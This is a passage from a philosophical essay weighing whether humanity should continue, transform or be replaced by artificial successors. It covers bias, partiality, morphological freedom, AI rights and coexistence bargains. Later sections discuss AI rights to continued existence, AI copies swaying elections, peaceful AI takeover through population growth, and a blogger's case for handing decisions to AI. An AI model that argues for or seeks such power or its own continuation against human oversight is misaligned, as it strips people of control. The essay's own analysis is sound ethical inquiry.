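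The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements. If it is right, the discomfort, and so the appeal of such ideas, should be greatest among people closest to the development of advanced AI, which could be measured. But even if the ideas do appeal most to these people, the reason might be that they are the first to hear the arguments or to understand what the machines could become. Kulveit also says that people can relieve the discomfort in other ways, such as by believing that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

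Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons only briefly, in an appendix. A commenter on the post objects to explaining opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and says that one could write much the same story about AI safety. Kulveit replies that he has somewhat similar worries about the spread of ideas about AI doom. One could also explain attachment to humanity this way, since it is comforting to think that we are irreplaceable and that our deaths have a purpose, and comforting ideas spread whether or not they are true. Because each side can explain the other's view like this, such explanations do little to settle who is right. They are more useful to someone examining her own views, who may notice that she accepted an argument just when it made her feel better.

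### Evidence of bias

Some findings that people cite as proof of bias are weak evidence of it. People may be unable to say why they want humanity to continue, but most cannot say why they love their friends either. An evolutionary origin does not prove that an attachment is a bias, and neither does the fact that people would have become attached to something else in other circumstances. The number of people who share the attachment also matters little. Tworek and Cimpian point out that slavery and child labour were common throughout history, which does not mean that anyone ought to have practised them.

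If people changed their answer when the scenario was reversed, that would be better evidence of bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people a wonderful but simulated life. Most people say they would not plug in. De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine, and then asked whether they would like to leave it. When he told them only that their real life was quite different from the one they knew, 46% chose to stay. If they had cared only about living in reality, nearly all should have left.

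One could do the same with *Replace* by asking participants to imagine that they are artificial beings who replaced the first humans long ago, and that they could now let humans take over again, who would live slightly better lives. Many would probably refuse. But Cohen's principle also implies that they should refuse, because they would now be the existing valuable beings, and partiality would at least permit them to. So reversing the story alone cannot show whether people refuse because of a bias or for one of these reasons.

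A more revealing experiment would vary how much there is to conserve. Researchers could describe two distant societies to people who belong to neither, and say that one exists and the other could painlessly replace it. Some participants would be told that the existing society is rich in friendship and art, and others that it has almost none of either. If both groups demanded equally large gains before accepting the replacement, their preference would not depend on the value of what exists. If the second group demanded much less, at least part of the preference would depend on that value. Even a partial bias could change a decision. Suppose someone gives humanity a margin of 60, but she would give 20 of that to any arrangement already in place, including a rule about credit hours. Her corrected margin is 40, so by her own standards she should accept *Replace*, which offers a gain of 50.

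## What the commitment may demand of others

Someone might correct for every bias she can find in her attachment to humanity and still want humanity to continue. She then has to decide what that attachment entitles her to ask of people who want to become posthuman or have artificial children. Some opponents of successionism think the attachment needs no justification, but if that is true, the successionists' wishes may not need one either.

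### Whether a preference needs a justification

The writer Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity, but she doesn't claim that humans are more valuable than any successor could be. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that counted only biological humans. She objects because she prefers her own kind, a preference she thinks biology gave her. She would not have her relatives sterilised so that kinder and cleverer people could take their place, and she feels much the same about humanity. She accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the one before and has its approval, as more or less happened when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees farm llamas, and the llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and inherit the planet.

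One could reply that people also seem to have an inborn wish to hurt those who oppose them, and most of us try to suppress it. Panickssery can answer that her preference survives reflection and that declining to create a successor hurts nobody, which is enough to show that she is making no obvious mistake. It is less clear how she could answer an engineer who has reflected just as carefully and would rather machines took our place. Critics argue that if all preferences are equally valid, only power can decide between them. People who build advanced AI have a good deal of power, and the machines might one day have more.

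This reply is partly right. If no preference is better justified than any other, it doesn't follow that whoever wins is right. But the loser may have no argument that the winner is bound to accept.

Panickssery looks for such an argument in what the two sides share. She expects a stranger to want everyone to have the right to favour their own families, though she doesn't expect him to prefer her family to his own. This argument is promising between people who need the same protection. It is less useful against someone powerful enough not to need protection, and a man who regards an artificial child as his own could claim the same right.

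### Realists, subjectivists and constructivists

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should eventually let AI systems make most of the important decisions, once we have good evidence that they are trustworthy and better at philosophy than we are, and that if they discovered moral truths that conflicted with our aims, we should change them. Similarly, a man about to drink poison without knowing it has a reason not to drink it, because he wouldn't want to if he knew more.

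But the moral truth might include reasons of partiality. A realist can think it true that parents have a special reason to care for their own children, and that humans have one to care for humanity. A wise machine would then tell us that we may choose *Continue* even though *Replace* contains more value. Realism doesn't favour either side until we know what the moral truths are. It does imply that both people who love humanity and successionists could be wrong, however long they have reflected.

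Subjectivists hold that what a person has reason to do depends on her own attitudes, so Panickssery and the engineer can defend their choices equally easily. She can still condemn what he does, since subjectivism doesn't require anyone to be neutral about other people's aims. But she can't tell him that he has a reason to stop unless something he already cares about gives him one. He will often have such a reason, because most engineers have parents and friends who don't want to be the last of their kind.

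Constructivists hold that values are built from the standpoint of those who value things, for example by asking which principles they would all accept under fair conditions. A constructivist can agree with Williams that there is no cosmic point of view and still deny that power decides the question. The engineer should be wary of a principle that lets anybody replace a population whenever a better one becomes available, and so should his successors, since something better could replace them in turn. But he could also reasonably reject a principle that lets other people forbid him to alter his own body.

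*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) considers a social contract that people choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. The rules they choose depend on who takes part. If they might turn out to be artificial, they will want rules that protect artificial persons. If they might turn out to be anyone who *could* exist, they are in effect choosing which population to create, and may well choose the one with the better lives. So a constructivist who wants to protect *Continue* has to limit the contract to those who will exist. This limit is reasonable, because someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to value anything, but Shiller would say that it assumes what he disputes.

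As a fallback in case there are no objective values, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that AI systems act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the share of humans who would accept it after ideal reflection. In the blogger's example, half the seats go to people who want the largest total of welfare, 30% to people who think only effects on particular individuals matter, and 20% to people who think an extra life is good only above a certain level of welfare. Attachment to humanity would be represented only as far as it survived reflection, and other members could outvote its supporters. But members who care intensely about the Earth could make a deal to protect it by giving up their say over distant galaxies.

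### People who want to change themselves

Continuing unchanged is hardest to demand of adults who want to change their own bodies. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives a right to do so from rights that most people already accept:

1. People have a right to life and a right to seek happiness.
2. They disagree about what happiness is and how to reach it, so they need freedom to act.
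3. Nobody is free if others control her body, so people have a right to their own bodies.
4. Freedom and the right to one's body together imply a right to modify it.
5. Thought depends on the brain, so freedom of thought extends this right to changes in the brain.

In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg argues that people are free to change their bodies and that others must not interfere, though nobody has to help or pay. The right also protects people who refuse to change. He imagines a health official who could save money by making every disabled person accept a cure, including those who have built their lives around their disabilities and don't want one. A defender of the human condition who fears compulsory enhancement has reason to like this part of the argument.

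The New Atlantis describes morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its furthest logical extreme, which a liberal could welcome. A more serious objection is that what someone does to her body may affect other people. Sloat argues in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy* that an absolute freedom could endanger future generations. Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults, and accepts in the later chapter that other duties limit the freedom. His argument therefore covers a woman's decision to stop ageing, but not what she does to her embryos.

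The scope of the right also depends on its basis. If the right is based on autonomy, it doesn't cover a man who wants to make himself permanently obedient, because the change would destroy his autonomy. Some transhumanists instead base the right on human nature, saying that changing ourselves is a central part of it. As Sandberg notes, this oddly implies that our capacity to change ourselves is the one thing we must not change.

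A defender of *Continue* might say that people who become posthuman damage something she has a stake in. If nearly everyone stops ageing, there may be no doctors who understand old bodies, and she may have nobody to grow old with. That loss is real, but a village also suffers when its young people leave, and few of us think the other villagers have a right to stop them. The villagers can ask them to stay, and can ask the government to keep the school open for the families that remain.

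Someone who wants to stay human has a better complaint if other people's changes put pressure on her, as when her employer begins to expect everyone to manage on four hours' sleep. A right against interference does little to help her, because nobody has touched her body. Sandberg discusses critics who argue that consent is not substantive unless people have things like trustworthy information, health care and a guaranteed income. The critics are right about people who refuse enhancement as well as people who want it. If a society lets people become posthuman, those who stay human can fairly ask it to keep an ordinary human life affordable.

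Sandberg also thinks a duty to become posthuman would be incompatible with morphological freedom, since under such a duty people who hesitated would be failing the species. Morphological freedom therefore counts as strongly against forcing *Transform* on everyone as against forcing *Continue* on everyone. People would probably choose a mixture of the two, since only 9% of the students whom Riis, Simmons and Goodwin surveyed would enhance their kindness, while at least 35% would enhance traits such as memory.

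### People who do not exist yet

A child born in *Continue* has not agreed to grow old, and a child whose parents gave them a posthuman body has not agreed to have it. Since future people haven't consented to either course, their lack of consent alone is not a reason to object to one rather than the other.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that parents should not close off choices their child could make as an adult. In a society with morphological freedom, someone who grows up human could decide at 25 to stop ageing, but someone designed to be a capable adult from the start could never have a childhood. Feinberg's idea therefore favours beginning life as a human being and choosing later. This supports much of what defenders of the human condition want concerning birth and dependence, but little of what they want concerning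 ageing and death. The argument works because ageing does most of its harm late in life, so a child loses almost nothing by waiting. If a benefit required changing the brain before birth, the parents would have to choose, and either choice would close off some of the child's options.

Some communities might want to remain human and raise their children to do the same. Their posthuman neighbours might regard having an unenhanced child as a kind of abuse and try to forbid it. The community can answer that this particular child would not otherwise have existed and that her life is worth living. That answer defends having her, but not withholding a treatment that could benefit her once she exists. Courts already make a similar distinction, in that they generally let parents bring up children in a strict religion but may order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse one.

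A ban on modifying embryos would not be neutral either. Sandberg reads UNESCO's declaration on the human genome as giving children a right to be born with an unmodified genome, and points out that this right can conflict with the declaration's demand that they have the best possible health. A child with a severe inherited disease may care more about her health than about having an unmodified genome.

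Future people will also have values of their own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the concern that people trying to align AI with human values are seeking too much control over the values that guide the future. He stresses that our own values include tolerance and helpfulness towards those with different values. Bentham's Bulldog imagines the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values, which nobody today would be grateful for. A defender of *Continue* who values birth for Arendt's reasons should be especially careful not to impose her values in this way. She can leave future people a world where they can still live a human life, but she can't require them to do so.

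### Artificial persons

If no artificial persons exist yet, declining to create them wrongs nobody. But once they exist, anyone who destroys one to keep the world human has killed a person. Partiality toward humans does not excuse this, just as a father's love for his daughter would not excuse him for drowning another child who competed with her for a scholarship.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* considers whether artificial persons might have a right to continued existence, which governments could override only for a compelling competing right such as human safety. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people might take an AI system offline temporarily without permanent harm, so its rights need not conflict with safety as often as one might expect. A system that resumes exactly where it stopped may lose much less than a prisoner, who never gets back the years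 he spends in a cell, though it would still lose its human friends if the pause lasted fifty years.

Rules could also limit which artificial persons people may create. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds should at least be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their situation. People who want humans to stay in charge might be tempted to make persons who cannot object to serving them, and rules like these would forbid that.

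The distinction between declining to create someone and harming someone is harder to apply when an existing artificial person wants offspring. If that person wanted to make a thousand copies of itself, a ban would not wrong the copies, since they would never exist, but it would restrict the person who wanted to make them. Human parents would regard a similar ban on having children as a terrible injury. So a community that is free to refuse to create artificial persons may lose some of that freedom once it has made the first one.

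The law still could not treat copying exactly like having a baby. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that artificial persons could cooperate with others on fair terms, but that if a system can copy itself and merge with its copies, there may be no clear answer to how many persons it contains. If a system made ten million copies of itself on the eve of an election, and each had a vote, the copies could decide the result in many countries. Limits on copying, or on the votes of copies, would be reasonable even to someone with no attachment to humanity. Artificial persons who didn't copy themselves would need these limits as much as humans would.

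*Artificial Persons* also allows that an artificial person might have no inner life. It could keep agreements and give reasons for its actions, but nothing would hurt it. Buchanan's account of moral status would give it the same standing as us, whereas a view that based moral status on feeling would give it none. Making such beings would risk either wronging them or sacrificing human interests for things that cannot be wronged. A defender of *Continue* can reasonably ask others not to create them until we know more, without claiming that humans matter more than anyone else.

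### Whether to wait

Only the successors could undo *Replace*, by choosing to bring humans back, whereas under *Continue* later generations could still choose *Replace*. This gives even people who lean towards replacement a reason to delay it.

Suppose a woman is 90% confident that the successors would be conscious and their future worth 150, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would be worth nothing. Replacing humanity now has an expected value of 0.9 × 150 = 135, which is more than the 100 of *Continue*. But suppose that by waiting she could find out whether they would be conscious. She could then replace humanity if they would be and keep it if they wouldn't, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 100 = 145. So she should wait if waiting costs less than 10. More generally, if p is her confidence and d is the cost of the delay, she should wait rather than replace humanity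 now if

d < 100 × (1 − p)

At 99% confidence, the delay is worth at most 1, but it may lose much less than that. If the value of each future accrues evenly over a million years, putting off *Replace* for a thousand years loses a thousandth of the gain of 50, or 0.05. Even a very confident successionist should then be willing to wait.

The calculation omits the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime and leaves no successors. For the woman who is 90% confident, a risk above about 7% would make waiting the worse choice. She could reduce that risk by preparing successors who would take over only if humanity were already dying out, as Lavazza and Vilaça suggest.

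The calculation also depends on our learning something while we wait. If nobody can find out whether a machine is conscious, people a century from now will be no better informed and will have the same reason to wait. Successionists may suspect that their opponents would welcome an indefinite delay. Anyone who honestly proposes a delay should say what research would be done during it and what evidence would end it.

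Delaying *Transform* does far more harm. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that become common with age. If new treatments could prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying them for ten years would lead to about 60 million deaths, which would be as irreversible as anything in *Replace*. A person who takes a drug to slow her ageing might also be able to stop taking it. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strong against replacing the species, fairly strong against genetic changes that spread to everyone's descendants, and weak against treatments that adults could later give up.

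Delay might not keep things as they are, either. Bentham's Bulldog expects values to drift over long periods towards whatever spreads most efficiently, unless somebody guides them. If only scrupulous people wait, others will make the decision. A useful delay would therefore need an agreement covering everyone able to act.

### Living side by side

Humans and artificial persons might share the future instead. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view with the view that any great future must differ radically from humanity today, and suggests that the two sides might trade. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a deal in which humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and reflective AI systems would decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

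Such a bargain is possible because the two sides want different things. Suppose value is proportional to resources, and humans keep 1% of them. The humans contribute 1 and the successors 148.5, so a successionist gets 149.5 instead of 150. If a defender of humanity gives its survival a margin of 60, the shared future is worth 209.5 to her, compared with 160 for *Continue*. She should therefore prefer sharing even to having everything, unless she minds humans becoming a small minority, as many people would. Humans might then be like the speakers of a language that survives in only one valley, who can still talk to one another but have lost much that their grandparents had.

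The bargain also has to last. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making AI systems legal persons that own their weights (the numbers that store what a system has learned) and the computing power they run on. They would then benefit from a legal order that protected them from humans and from one another. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* likewise suggests that a stable legal status might encourage AI systems to cooperate. Hendrycks argues that when a powerful successor protects its predecessors, it strengthens a norm that it may need when something more powerful succeeds it.

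These are good reasons for any party that might lose its advantage, but weak ones for a system so far ahead of everyone else that it expects no rival or successor. AI systems might also adopt a narrower norm that protects older AI systems but not humans.

Population growth could undo the bargain without anyone breaking it. Suppose there is one artificial person for every hundred humans, and the number of artificial persons doubles every year while the human population stays the same. After seven years they outnumber humans, and after twenty there are more than ten thousand of them for each human. If everyone has an equal vote, humans will then decide very little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this could be a good way to hand over control, much as each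 human generation hands over to the next.

Humans could survive under such an arrangement and still lose something important. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. People in a human reserve, for example, might run their own schools and hospitals but have no say in whether the reserve continued. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing decisions to AI systems with electing representatives, but it is far from clear that humans could dismiss the systems as voters can dismiss their representatives.

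*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that reciprocity strengthens coexistence and governance stabilises it, while unlimited interdependence and too little reversibility endanger it. The point about reversibility is plausible, though the model provides no evidence from any real society. Humans would be safer if they could still feed and defend themselves and could withdraw from arrangements that went badly. Hendrycks adds that agents who feel cornered may stop cooperating because they have nothing left to lose, and that a community should leave them a visible way to regain their standing. This is good advice for dealing with humans too, since people who expected to lose everything might well attack while they still could.

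Coexistence could also end peacefully if fewer people in each generation chose a human life. Nobody would have broken the bargain or wronged the people who remained human, and they could only try to persuade their children to do the same.

### Verdicts on the three futures

The case for going beyond humanity and the four cases for preserving it support commitments of different strengths. These range from an attachment that people are not mistaken to have to a commitment that a community may enforce.

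| Position | *Continue* | *Transform* | *Replace* | Strength of commitment supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond humanity | Acceptable, but worse than the alternatives | Good for many who choose it | Good if the cost to living people is low | At most, people may act on it |
| Human dignity | Required only while no other beings can bear responsibility | Acceptable if people choose freely and keep equal rights | Wrong only if the successors might be unable to bear responsibility | Everyone has a reason, which ends once others can take over the responsibility |
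| Human limits | Keeps the goods that need limits | A loss mainly if childhood or all risk disappears | No objection if the successors have suitable limits | Everyone has a reason to keep some limits |
| Existing value | Best unless the gain from change exceeds the margin | Acceptable if it conserves enough | Must overcome the full margin | Everyone has a reason |
| Partiality to humanity | Humans may choose it | Humans may accept it if the change is gradual | Humans may refuse it, within limits | Those who have the attachment may act on it |

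None of these positions entitles a community to force adults to stay human. Jonas comes closest, since he thinks humanity has no right to end itself even if everyone agrees. But a ban on ending the species would leave most individuals free to change, as long as enough people remained who could bear responsibility.

A community may still enforce rules that happen to protect the human condition if it has other grounds for them. It may stop a company from killing or sterilising people to make room for machines, because people have rights over their own lives and bodies. It may also forbid a small group from releasing successors that could displace everyone else, even painlessly, because a few people should not make a decision that affects everybody so deeply. A successionist who believes in democracy can accept both rules, and can ask for the same restraint if a small group of opponents tries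 to ensure that nobody can ever become anything but human.
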